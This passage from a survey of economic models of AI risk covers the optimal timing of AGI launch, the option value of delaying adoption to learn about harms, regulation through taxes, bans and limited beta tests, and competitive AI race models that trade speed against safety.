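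In Growiec and Prettner's table, a more patient planner also accepts more risk at a curvature of 1 and less at 2. Utility is unbounded at a curvature of 1, so a patient planner cares most about the enormous wealth of the distant future. At 2, utility is bounded and nearly all the benefit of growth comes early, while extinction prevents every later generation from living.

These limits all compare AI now with no AI ever, so none of them shows how much risk is acceptable to launch today instead of in ten years. Future generations would lose very little from a ten-year delay if it made their existence more likely. People alive today would lose more, since roughly 600 million of them would die during the delay, at 170,000 deaths a day.

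### Whether delay makes AI safer

Bostrom therefore adds a version in which safety work reduces the risk over time. In a simplified form, people face a yearly chance of death $m_0$ before launch and $m_1$ after it, and the risk of a catastrophic launch falls at a rate $s$ a year. Life expectancy is highest if society launches when the risk reaches

$$P^* = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{s + m_0}.$$

With 40 years of life expectancy before launch and 1,400 after it, $m_0$ is 2.5% and $m_1$ is about 0.07%. If the risk starts at 50% and safety work lowers it by 10% a year, society should wait about nine and a half years, until the risk is 19%. If safety work lowers it by 50% a year, society should wait just under five years, until the risk is below 5%. At only 1% a year, society should launch at once, because deaths during the wait would outweigh the gain in safety. Waits are therefore longest when safety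 progress is moderate, as Bostrom also finds in the full model.

If life after launch is no better than life now, discounting the future favours waiting, because people give less weight to the extra centuries of life. If life after launch is much better, discounting can favour an earlier launch. Bostrom concludes that for many settings the best plan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning fast research up to AGI, then a short pause before full deployment. This plan treats the speed of research and the speed of deployment separately, though people often lump them together. It makes most sense if researchers learn more about safety from a finished system than from its predecessors. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

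The acceptable wait also depends on what people lose by waiting. Bostrom's figures for life expectancy imply that people alive today should wait up to about four years to remove a 10% risk of extinction. At a curvature of 1, Growiec and Prettner's planner would wait up to about eight years to remove the same risk, if growth continued at 1.75% in the meantime. At a curvature of 1.5, their planner would wait forever rather than accept it.

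The rate of safety progress is an assumption in all these calculations, and nobody has measured it well. Houlden's extension of Jones's model, *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024), lets a pause reduce the risk. According to an August 2025 correction, the original code missed the best solution in some cases, and pausing is worthwhile under some settings in the new code. But safety researchers may need advanced systems to work on, so stopping capability research might slow them down too. On the other hand, capability research might run ahead of safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that if transformative AI is close, even a few years in which safety research advances and dangerous research doesn't could be quite valuable. People might also learn during a delay how dangerous AI is, but these models leave out that benefit because their planners already know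 the odds.

### One decision for everyone

Jones's planner chooses how far to go with AI, and Bostrom calculates the best launch date, both by explicitly weighing gains against losses. Aschenbrenner and Trammell's planner takes the speed of technology as given and chooses only how much to spend on safety. Their result therefore describes how faster growth would affect risk, but not why anyone would choose faster growth.

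In each case one decision-maker chooses for everyone and has no rivals. Growiec and Prettner expect that a few political leaders and company executives will actually decide, and suspect that these people are unusually willing to take existential risks. But Jones's rule, applied person by person, implies that richer people would accept less risk. Under log utility, someone who consumes a quarter as much as the average American values a year of life at about 4.6 years of consumption, and would accept even the 2% hazard rate for a while. Someone who consumes more than 55 times the average, or about \$2.2 million a year, already values a year of life at more than 10 years of consumption, and would refuse even the 1% hazard rate from the start.

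If rich executives press ahead anyway, the gain in their own consumption does little to explain why. They may think the risk is lower or care less about extinction than the model assumes, or they may hope for a longer life. They may also expect a rival to build the system if they don't, in which case stopping gives up the gains and removes little of the danger. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, one commenter raised the same problem for safety spending, arguing that countries that fear conquest may pay for dangerous technology however rich they become.

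## The value of waiting to learn about harms

A delay can help even if it doesn't make AI safer, because it lets people find out how harmful AI is before they commit to deploying it.

### Deploy now or wait a year

Suppose a government can deploy an AI system across the country now or in a year's time, and only the next two years matter. The system produces \$10 billion of benefits a year. There is a 20% chance that it is harmful, in which case it also causes \$40 billion of damage a year. Its expected net benefit is \$2 billion a year, so a government that could never learn more would deploy it at once and expect to gain \$4 billion.

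Now suppose that research will reveal within a year whether the system is harmful, and that nobody can undo the deployment. If the government waits, it gives up \$2 billion this year but avoids a 20% chance of a \$30 billion net loss next year, an expected loss of \$6 billion. Waiting is better by \$4 billion, which is the option value of waiting.

The decision reverses if either assumption changes. The table gives the expected gain over the two years, in billions of dollars.

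| | Research reveals the harm within a year | Only deployment reveals the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment is permanent | Deploy now: 4. Wait: **8** | Deploy now: **4**. Wait: 2 |
| Government can undo deployment | Deploy now: **10**. Wait: 8 | Deploy now: **10**. Wait: 2 |

If the government can switch the system off, it can collect this year's \$2 billion and still avoid next year's damage. If the harm can be discovered only by deploying the system, the government learns nothing about it by waiting a year.

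Learning can justify deploying a system that loses money on average. At a 30% chance of harm, the system costs \$2 billion a year on average, and a government that could never learn would reject it. But if the government can undo the deployment and has no other way to learn, it should deploy, because it loses \$2 billion on average this year and has a 70% chance of gaining \$10 billion next year.

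### Sectors that cannot switch back

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can use an old technology of quality $Q_O$, which improves at rate $g_O$, or a new one of quality $Q_N$, which improves at the faster rate $g_N$. The new technology may lead to a disaster, such as a wave of disinformation or AI-aided cyberattacks. After a disaster, every sector that uses the new technology causes damage of $\delta Q_N$ a year, where $\delta$ differs between sectors. Most sectors would then want to return to the old technology, but each has a chance $\eta$ of being unable to. For instance, schools might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that the models harm learning.

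Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. Let $\mu$ be the probability that one is, and $\lambda$ the hazard rate if it is. As long as nothing happens, people become more confident that the technology is safe:

$$\dot\mu = -\lambda\mu(1-\mu).$$

If $\mu$ starts at 20% and $\lambda$ is 5% a year, $\mu$ falls to 8% after twenty quiet years and to 3% after forty.

A planner with discount rate $\rho$ moves a sector to the new technology when

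$$\alpha Q_N - Q_O \;>\; \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O} + \frac{(\delta-\alpha)\,Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right],$$

where $\alpha$ measures how well the new technology suits the sector. The left side is the extra output from using it this year. On the right, $\mu\lambda\eta$ is the chance per year that a disaster strikes and the sector is stuck. The bracket is what a stuck sector loses. It loses all the future output of the old technology, and it causes damage that exceeds the new technology's own output for ever. (Acemoglu and Lensman concentrate on the case where damage is at least as large as output, so that $\delta \ge \alpha$.)

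Rearranging gives a damage threshold:

$$L = \alpha + (\rho-g_N)\left[\frac{\alpha - Q_O/Q_N}{\mu\lambda\eta} - \frac{Q_O/Q_N}{\rho-g_O}\right].$$

Sectors whose potential damage $\delta$ is below the threshold $L$ should use the new technology, and the others should wait. The threshold rises as the new technology improves relative to the old one and as $\mu$ falls. Sectors therefore adopt the technology gradually, starting with those that could do the least damage.

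Adoption also tends to accelerate if sectors differ in how much damage the new technology could do. Expected damage is proportional to $\mu$, so each time $\mu$ halves, the planner can tolerate roughly twice as much potential damage. A fall from 8% to 4% therefore adds some sectors, and a fall from 4% to 2% adds a larger number. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) shows that if sectors differ instead in how much they gain from the technology, learning tends to make adoption slow down over time.

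In their numerical example, the discount rate is 4% and the old technology improves by 2% a year. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors would be stuck after a disaster. They set $\mu$ at 20% initially, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they want to include lesser harms too. Their formula then gives these shares of sectors using the new technology, for two values of $g_N$:

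| Year | $\mu$ | Planner, 2.6% | Planner, 3.8% | Firms, 2.6% | Firms, 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% | 7% | 12% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% | 92% | 37% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% | 100% | 97% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The planner takes about 40 years to complete adoption in the slower case and almost 60 in the faster one. Caution explains only part of this delay. The two technologies also start out equally good, so the planner has no reason to switch at first. With growth of 2.6%, if the new technology were 30% better from the start, the first sectors would switch immediately and the last after about 33 years instead of 43.

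### Why faster growth can slow adoption

In the planner's two columns, the faster technology starts slightly earlier than the slower one but then spreads more slowly.

When damage is proportional to quality, a technology that improves faster also becomes dangerous faster. In a sector stuck with the technology, this damage keeps growing forever, and its total present value is today's excess damage multiplied by $1/(\rho-g_N)$, where $\rho$ is the discount rate and $g_N$ is the technology's growth rate. The multiplier is 71 when growth is 2.6% and 500 when it is 3.8%. Switching a year earlier gains only one year of extra output. Faster growth therefore raises the potential loss by much more than the gain from switching early, so the planner does better to wait until a disaster looks very unlikely. As $g_N$ approaches the discount rate, adoption falls to zero.

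The result holds only if damage is large and proportional to the technology's quality. Faster growth would speed up adoption in a sector if a disaster did less damage there than the new technology adds in output, or if the damage were a fixed amount. Acemoglu and Lensman think proportional damage fits AI better, since better language models write more persuasive disinformation. That is plausible for misuse, though defences may improve along with the models. Acemoglu and Lensman also point out that any chance of large damage lengthens the best delay, even if expected damage is small.

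Two other assumptions matter at least as much. The planner is risk neutral, so utility has no curvature. Curvature would probably weaken the effect, because the largest damage falls on a much richer society. The model also requires growth to stay below the discount rate, since otherwise future output would have infinite value. It therefore can't represent the 20% growth that Trammell and Korinek calculate for fully automated production, or even a lasting 5%. The paradox is a good reason not to assume that a more valuable technology calls for faster adoption, but it doesn't show how fast society should adopt AI that transforms growth.

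### Firms that ignore part of the damage

Firms in the model use the same rule as the planner, except that they replace the social damage $\delta$ with the part they bear themselves, $\gamma$. The table's last two columns use Acemoglu and Lensman's example, in which $\gamma$ is the square root of $\delta$. A firm that could do damage worth four times its output therefore acts as if the damage were worth only twice its output. Firms finish adopting in about 30 years in the slower case and 40 in the faster one, more than a decade before the planner in both cases.

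A government could correct this with a tax on using the new technology equal to the expected damage that a firm ignores:

$$\tau = \mu\lambda\eta\,\frac{\delta-\gamma}{\rho-g_N}\,Q_N.$$

The right tax differs between sectors. Suppose AI in social media could do damage worth 4 times the sector's output, of which companies would bear 1.2 times output, while AI in invoicing could do damage worth 1.5 times output. With growth of 2.6%, a planner would let invoicing switch to AI in year 24 and social media in year 40. Invoicing needs no tax because its companies would bear all the damage. Without a tax, social media companies would switch in year 21. The tax that corrects their incentive is about 40% of the sector's output in year 21 and falls to 16% by year 40 as a disaster becomes less likely.

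If the government has to charge every sector the same tax, it can delay adoption, but firms that bear less damage will always switch first. A tax high enough to keep AI out of social media until year 40 would keep it out of invoicing for even longer, and the economy would lose at least 16 years of safe gains. A single tax gives the best outcome only if the sectors that do more damage also bear more of it.

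Acemoglu and Lensman's alternative is to ban the new technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leave the other sectors free to use it. In this example, banning it in social media until year 40 achieves exactly what the planner wants. They prove that some policy of this kind always improves on no regulation when every firm ignores part of the damage, and that combining it with a tax generally does better than the ban alone. The government needs some idea of which sectors are dangerous. The EU assumed it had this knowledge when it proposed stricter rules for "high risk" uses of AI.

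### Learning from time or from use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the technology's harms at the same speed whether every sector uses it or none does. They defend this as a simplification, arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and shows that much of the case for delay depends on it.

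Gans considers a planner who learns about harm only by adopting AI. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted. Return to the government whose deployment is permanent, with a 20% chance of harm, and let it deploy in a share $x$ of the country this year. Its expected gain in billions of dollars is

$$2(1+x) + 6x(1-x).$$

The first term is the gain without learning, and the second is the value of what the government learns. Deploying in a larger share $x$ of the country makes the government more likely to discover the harm but leaves less of the country to protect. The gain is largest, at \$4.7 billion, when $x$ is two thirds. Without learning, the government would have deployed everywhere, so the chance to learn makes it more cautious.

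Learning by use can, by contrast, lead a pessimistic government to deploy more. At a 27% chance of harm, it would never deploy without learning. With learning by use, it should deploy in about 45% of the country, even though deployment is irreversible. At 30%, what it would learn no longer justifies the risk. If deployment is reversible, Gans finds that learning by use either favours faster adoption or makes no difference, and that lab learning doesn't affect the first year's decision.

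The two models share the same logic but differ on where evidence of harm comes from, which probably depends on the harm. A laboratory can test whether an AI model helps people break into computers before its release. But Gans points out that laboratories detect direct effects and can miss changes in how people behave. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial but still change its users over several years. In education, AI could make students less motivated by complicating assessment, or help them through personal tuition, and testing the software alone wouldn't reveal which effect was larger.

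The case for adopting AI early to learn about its harms is much weaker when the harm could be catastrophic, because people must survive it to use what they learn. Gans mostly considers harms like those of earlier information technology, including job losses and misinformation. A government can also prepare for these harms by strengthening cybersecurity or social insurance. If it can undo adoption, such preparation weakens the case for adopting early to learn, because undoing adoption would then avoid less damage.

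### Small releases and optimistic developers

Learning from use doesn't have to mean fast adoption if a small release reveals enough. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), an article for a general audience, Gans himself recommends small experiments over a pause. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint, model such experiments as beta tests, in which a developer first releases a system to a limited number of users. The chance of learning something from $m$ users is

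$$\pi(m) = (m/\kappa)^a, \qquad a<1,$$

up to $\kappa$ users, who are enough to make it certain. The first users therefore teach the most. If $\kappa$ is 10 million and $a$ is 0.25, a test on 100,000 people has a 32% chance of revealing the harm, compared with 1% if learning were proportional to use.

The case for speed changes if a small trial can reveal harm. Suppose a trial on 1% of the country is enough to show whether the reversible system with a 30% chance of harm is in fact harmful. The trial costs \$20 million on average this year, and the expected gain over two years is \$6.98 billion, compared with \$5 billion from deploying everywhere. But rare accidents may not occur in a small test, and effects that arise only when nearly everyone uses AI won't appear. Gans's argument for wider use still applies to those harms.

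A developer who expects to bear some of the harm will run such tests voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, the restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. They conclude, however, that developers release too much, skip tests that a planner would require, and expose more people than necessary when they do test.

The obvious remedy, making developers pay for any harm that occurs, works if developers and society agree on the odds of harm but fails if developers are more optimistic. Suppose the developer of the \$10 billion system thinks the chance of harm is 10%, while the regulator thinks it is 30%. The developer expects to pay \$4 billion in damages and releases the system. The regulator expects \$12 billion in damages and would have stopped it. Liability deters developers even less if the damages could exceed what they can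 pay.

The regulator could instead charge for expected harm in advance. But an optimistic developer also overestimates the chance that a test will end in approval, so it wants to test on too many people. A tax that corrects this depends on the developer's beliefs, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose a two-stage rule. The regulator first either allows full release or limits the developer to a test of a set size, then uses the results to approve or withdraw the system. Since the developer always wants at least as many users as the regulator does, a limit works even if the regulator doesn't know the developer's beliefs.

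They treat permanent release as a special case and find that testing then has no value, so the regulator should simply approve systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm. This follows from representing permanence by giving the second period no weight. But in the earlier example with a permanent system and a 20% chance of harm, a trial on 1% of the country that revealed whether the system was harmful would raise the expected gain from \$4 billion to almost \$8 billion, because the other 99% could still refuse it.

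### When only the developer learns

In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) drop the assumption that the regulator sees the evidence. In their model, a developer learns privately while doing irreversible research, and the regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn or how quickly. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy that does best in the worst case, across every way the developer might learn.

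That policy consists of a fixed fee for doing the research, no further tax, and a hard limit on how far the research may go. Below the limit, the developer responds fully to what it learns. If it becomes worried enough to stop, the regulator would want to stop too, because the developer always prefers more research than the regulator does. The limit is needed because the developer may also want to continue when the regulator would want to stop. Suppose the next stage of research gains \$10 billion if the technology is safe and does \$200 billion of damage if it isn't, of which the developer bears \$30 billion. The developer continues whenever it thinks the chance of harm is below 25%, but society should continue only below about 5%. If a period without signs of harm lowers the developer's estimate from 20% to 10%, the developer continues even though society should still stop.

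In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a period without observed harm is a good reason to expand. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, it can be misleading because the developer already needs too little reassurance to continue. They show that a tax that rises steadily with research can lead to unlimited losses in the worst case, since the developer may learn just enough to keep going. They would let the limit change over time, but only in response to what the regulator has learned independently. Their approach is the most cautious of the four, partly because it prepares for the worst case regardless of how likely it is. It is most convincing where regulators lack the expertise to check a laboratory's claims.

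### Who chooses, and what waiting costs them

These models describe different speeds, and Acemoglu and Lensman's describes the speed of adoption. Firms in a market choose when to adopt, and adopting a month earlier gains them a month of extra output. In year 20 of the slower case, that is about \$1 billion for a sector that would produce \$100 billion a year with the old technology. A firm bears the fraction $\gamma/\delta$ of any damage. The model therefore explicitly links the gain from adopting to the speed of adoption. It takes as given when the new technology arrives and how fast it improves, so a ban on adoption in half the economy has no effect on research in the model, although it would presumably cost developers much of their revenue.

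Guerreiro and colleagues model the release decision of a single developer who collects everything users are willing to pay. Koh and Sanguanmoo's developer chooses how far to take its research, whereas Jones's stopping rule is set in calendar time. None of these firms or developers loses customers to a rival while it waits. An AI company with a close competitor could lose customers this way, so it may deploy even when waiting has a large option value for society.

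## The reward for arriving first

Long before AI companies faced the threat of losing customers to a faster rival, economists included it in their models of research. Whether the threat makes research faster than is best for society depends on how much of the winner's gain is taken from others.

### Business stealing and spillovers

Business stealing and spillovers pull in opposite directions in Aghion and Howitt's *A Model of Growth Through Creative Destruction* (1992), and a simplified version shows when each one wins. Suppose customers value a product at $Y$ a year, each new version multiplies that value by $\gamma$, and new versions arrive at a rate of $\lambda$ a year. The maker of the newest version keeps a share $m$ of the value as profit, and the discount rate is $r$. One invention is then worth

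$$\underbrace{\frac{m\,\gamma\,Y}{r+\lambda}}_{\text{to the inventor}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\frac{(\gamma-1)\,Y}{r-\lambda(\gamma-1)}}_{\text{to society}}.$$

The inventor profits from the whole product until the next version appears, whereas society gains only the improvement but keeps it forever.

Suppose a product is worth \$1 billion a year, 30% of that is profit, the discount rate is 10%, and a new version arrives every five years on average. A version that is 5% better is worth \$1.05 billion to its inventor but only \$0.56 billion to society, so inventors put in too much effort. If the new version is 25% better, they put in too little, because it is worth \$1.25 billion to its inventor and \$5 billion to society.

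The newcomer's reward depends as much on pricing as on the size of the improvement. If the old leader responds by cutting its price to cost, the newcomer can charge only for the improvement. The 5% better version is then worth \$0.17 billion to its inventor, less than a third of its value to society. AI developers would therefore have too strong an incentive to release small upgrades that win customers at full price, and too weak an incentive to make a large advance that rivals quickly build on.

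Theory alone can't determine which case is more common. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, estimated that research by US companies returned about 55% a year to society and 21% to the company that paid for it. Spillovers outweighed business stealing on average, but the estimate covers ordinary research in the 1980s and 1990s, very little of which could have caused a catastrophe.

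### Patent races

In a patent race, the first firm to make an invention takes the whole prize. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models firms that each pay for a yearly chance of success. When more firms enter, each one invests less, but the invention still arrives sooner. Each firm invests more than would be best for everyone.

The reason is again business stealing, since a rival would often have made the same invention a little later. Let $H$ be the rivals' combined chance of success per year and $s$ the share of the invention's social value that the winner keeps (Loury assumes it keeps everything). In this kind of race,

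$$\frac{\text{private gain from extra speed}}{\text{social gain from extra speed}} = s\left(1+\frac{H}{r}\right).$$

With a discount rate of 5% and a single rival that has a 20% chance of success each year, a developer that would keep all the social value of winning has five times the socially optimal incentive to hurry. If it would keep only a fifth of that value, its incentive is optimal.

If a company keeps only the 2% of the social gain that Nordhaus estimated for the average innovator, its incentive to hurry is a tenth of what it should be. Business stealing would make up the difference only if $H$ were 2.45 a year, meaning rivals would need about five months on average to catch up. The leading AI developers may well be that close to each other. A company with a small share of the gain could then have roughly the right incentive to hurry, but only if hurrying did no damage.

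### When competition encourages research

The prize, treated as fixed so far, depends on how hard firms compete once they have their products. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) distinguishes firms that are level with a rival from firms that are behind. Suppose a firm that is ahead earns \$100 million a year and a firm that is behind earns nothing. If two level firms compete gently, each earns \$40 million, so pulling ahead is worth \$60 million. If they undercut each other until neither makes a profit, pulling ahead is worth the full \$100 million. For a firm that is behind, catching up is worth \$40 million under gentle competition and nothing under fierce competition.

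Fierce competition makes firms with similar technology innovate faster, but it makes laggards give up. As competition intensifies, more industries end up with a clear leader and a discouraged follower, so innovation first rises with competition and then falls. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues found this inverted U in data on 311 British companies from 1973 to 1994. They measured competition by profit margins and innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Hashmi repeated the analysis in 2013 with US manufacturers and found a mildly negative relationship, so the shape probably depends on the country and the period.

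Aghion, Jones and Jones apply the same reasoning to AI. If AI makes it easier to copy a rival's product, a moderate threat of imitation could push leaders to innovate in industries where competition is weak. Very rapid imitation would leave them too little profit to make innovation worthwhile. AI could also weaken competition, because large platforms collect more data than a new entrant can. Aghion and his coauthors don't estimate the size of either effect. If today's leading developers are roughly level, the model implies that tougher competition makes them move faster, but it doesn't include the danger that speed might create.

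### Winning by cutting safety

Models of an AI race add the risk of disaster. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), each team starts with a given level of skill and chooses how safe to make its AI, but safety slows it down. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its safety $s$ is the chance that the world avoids disaster. A losing team gets a fraction $1-e$ of the winner's payoff, where $e$ measures the enmity between them.

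Suppose there are two teams that know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. The follower can win by cutting its safety to just below $s-\Delta$, which is worth about $s-\Delta$ to it. Accepting defeat is worth $(1-e)s$. The leader therefore stays ahead only if its own safety is no higher than

$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity ($e=1$), the leader's AI has a 20% chance of being safe. Halving the enmity raises the chance to 40%. A bigger lead also makes the world safer, because the leader can be more cautious before the follower finds it worthwhile to overtake.

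Armstrong and colleagues find that more teams can raise the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill, and that, to their surprise, information raises it too. Suppose skill is spread evenly between 0 and 0.6 and enmity is complete. If two teams don't know either team's skill, each chooses a safety of 30%. If both know both teams' skill, the winner's safety equals its lead in skill, which averages only 20%. With five teams, safety is 12% without this information and averages 10% with it. A team that knows it is level with a rival cuts safety drastically, whereas a team without that knowledge chooses the same moderate level however close its rival is.

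The teams in the model choose how much caution to give up rather than how fast to work, and the model doesn't include an arrival date for the technology. It also treats the value of winning as fixed, so it can't show how a larger economic gain would affect the race.

### How many rivals are too many

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of developers. Each developer chooses how few restrictions to put on its technology, and a catastrophe happens if anyone crosses an unknown threshold. If nobody crosses it, developers with fewer restrictions are more likely to win. When the prize is small compared with the harm, the incentive to go slightly further than everyone else is proportional to $(N-1)/N^2$, where $N$ is the number of developers. This fraction is 0.25 for two developers, 0.22 for three and 0.09 for ten.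 The danger is therefore greatest with two developers, because a small advantage is less likely to decide the contest when there are more of them.

In Polborn's model, developers with more restrictions than their rivals hurt their chances of winning without making the world any safer, so they relax their restrictions to match the most reckless developer. If a small advantage is decisive enough, every developer drops all restrictions, even when each would gain very little by winning.

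*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and its arrival is more likely to end in catastrophe.

They also identify a critical market size, beyond which firms keep racing even though each expects to lose from AGI. Suppose the winner gains \$100 billion if AGI is safe, there is a 30% chance that it is not, and a catastrophe costs every firm the equivalent of \$80 billion, whether or not it took part. With two equal firms, each expects to gain \$35 billion from winning and lose \$24 billion from catastrophe, a net gain of \$11 billion. With three, the expected gain from winning falls to about \$23 billion, slightly less than the expected loss from catastrophe, so each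 firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. With five, each expects a net loss of \$10 billion. But a firm that drops out expects to lose \$24 billion, because the others keep racing.

UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of them work, quotes Dziuda giving the same reason, that a firm's rivals are racing and a catastrophe would hit the firm whether or not it joined them. This could explain why executives sincerely warn about AI while spending billions to build it. They could equally think that the risk is small or that their own company would handle it better, and the model can't be used to determine which explanation is right.

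Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more money or chips always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on safety also changes at the critical size. The extra resources make AGI safer in a market with few firms, because firms spend part of them on safety, and more dangerous in a crowded market. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe if there were only two or three developers, but safer if there were ten.

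These results differ on the effect of the number of rivals because the models make different assumptions about what an extra rival changes. In *Racing to the Precipice*, an extra rival narrows the leader's likely margin. In Polborn's earlier paper it reduces the reward for a small advantage, and in the newer one it spreads the industry's resources more thinly. A regulator deciding whether to allow a merger between two AI developers would have to know which of these effects is largest, and nobody has measured them.

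### Three laboratories and eighteen months

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), an unreviewed working paper from November, models the race on a scale of months. It covers a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that outperforms the best human scientists in every field. Each of $N$ laboratories chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Safety knowledge builds up with time, so if progress is slower, researchers know more about safety when the most dangerous systems arrive, but the world is also exposed to existing systems for longer.

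A laboratory wants to maximise

$$U = e^{-(H_1+\dots+H_N)/N}\; e^{-rT}\,(B + p\,\Pi).$$

The first factor is the chance that no laboratory causes a catastrophe, and each laboratory's $H$ rises with its speed. The second discounts the payoff according to the laboratory's own arrival date $T$. The last is the payoff itself, which is a business worth $B$ plus a prize $\Pi$ that the laboratory wins with probability $p$. A one-month head start multiplies the laboratory's odds against any rival by $e^{\kappa}$.

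Now suppose one laboratory considers arriving a month sooner, starting from a position where all of them are level. Let $V$ be the amount of hazard that a month's delay by everyone would remove. The laboratory causes only its own share of the extra hazard, so hurrying costs it $V/N$. It gains $r$ from receiving everything a month earlier. It also gains a better chance of the prize, worth $\kappa(N-1)\pi/N$ of what it stands to receive, where $\pi$ is the prize's share of the industry's total value. It stops speeding up when the cost equals the gain. Multiplying both sides by $N$ gives

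$$V = Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi = \underbrace{r}_{\text{impatience}} + \underbrace{(N-1)r}_{\text{risk to others}} + \underbrace{\kappa(N-1)\pi}_{\text{contest}}.$$

A rule that set one speed for all laboratories to maximize their joint profits would only have to satisfy $V=r$. One of them wins the prize whatever the common speed, so the industry as a whole gains nothing from the contest.

For three laboratories, Gan uses a discount rate of 0.25% a month, a $\kappa$ of 0.075 and a prize worth half the industry's value. The three parts are then 0.25%, 0.50% and 7.5%, so a racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points, compared with 0.25 points under the common rule. A month's head start raises a laboratory's chance of the prize from 33.3% to 35.0%, which is worth 2.5% of everything it expects to receive. Because the laboratory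 bears only a third of the hazard, the contest part is three times that, or 7.5%.

| Setting | Computing power for research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each bears all the hazard it causes, contest remains | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| No reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
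| Common rule, delay of 12 months at most | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

In the model, computing power doubles every six months, so cutting the research share slows research much less than proportionally. Halving the share from 50% to 25% delays the end of the takeoff period by only four months.

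The share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on whether it is removed before or after the other force, each laboratory's disregard for part of the hazard it causes. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap to the chance under the common rule. If each laboratory first has to bear all the hazard it causes, the chance falls from 75% to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's share averages 65% across the two orders. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A laboratory that ignores two thirds of the hazard acts as if every benefit of speed, including the prize, were three times as large.

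If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap when it is removed first and 20% when it is removed second, an average of 44%. The prize for arriving first is then no longer the main cause of the danger, and making developers liable for harm would help more than making the contest less decisive.

One laboratory can't achieve much by slowing down alone. If it slows to the common rule's speed, its two rivals reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. Gan shows that after one laboratory slows down slightly, the others also slow down if the prize is large compared with their existing businesses, but speed up if it is small. UChicago Harris describes a more favourable result from the model with divided resources, in which competitors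 respond to a believable commitment by slowing down.

More safety research also makes racing less frightening, which offsets some of its benefit. Raising every laboratory's safety share from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe to 54%, while the research share rises from 50% to 75%. Gan draws the same conclusion about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but leaves each free to choose its speed.

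### Publishing everything

In the paper, open source would slow the race all the way to the common rule's speed. If every laboratory publishes its findings immediately, they all work from the same frontier and none can get ahead, so the contest disappears. Each laboratory's research also changes the arrival date and the hazard for everyone in the same proportion, so the laboratory weighs the full danger against the full benefit of an earlier arrival.

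This is the limiting case of the spillover argument from growth theory. Perfect spillovers remove the reward for being first. Growth economists usually consider this a problem because nobody then pays for research, but in this model it is a benefit because research is dangerous and companies do too much of it.

The result holds only if publication is complete and immediate. Gan acknowledges that a laboratory could withhold or delay some findings, which would partly restore the contest, and that foreign rivals could read what is published. The hazard in the model also comes only from the laboratories. If publication let thousands of other people, some of them careless or malicious, build the same systems, the danger could rise even as the laboratories slowed down. Releasing the weights of a finished model, which is what companies usually mean by open source, is quite different from sharing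 research as it happens.

### How far to trust the months

The 18 months are an input to the model. Gan takes them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes that laboratories at that speed spend half their computing power on research. Gan then sets $\kappa$, the pull of the prize, to the value that makes this their best choice. Discounting and ignored risk explain 0.75 of the 8.3 points, so the contest has to explain the other 7.5 by construction. The calculation shows how strong the prize would need to be if these laboratories were racing for profit at that speed, but not whether it is that strong.

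The results are also very sensitive to $\kappa$. At the fitted value, a year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds by 2.5. If it multiplied them by 1.6 instead, the takeoff period would last 29 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%. If it multiplied them by 6, laboratories would put everything they don't spend on safety into research. One could try to estimate $\kappa$ from how customers have responded when one developer released a better model than its rivals, but Gan doesn't.

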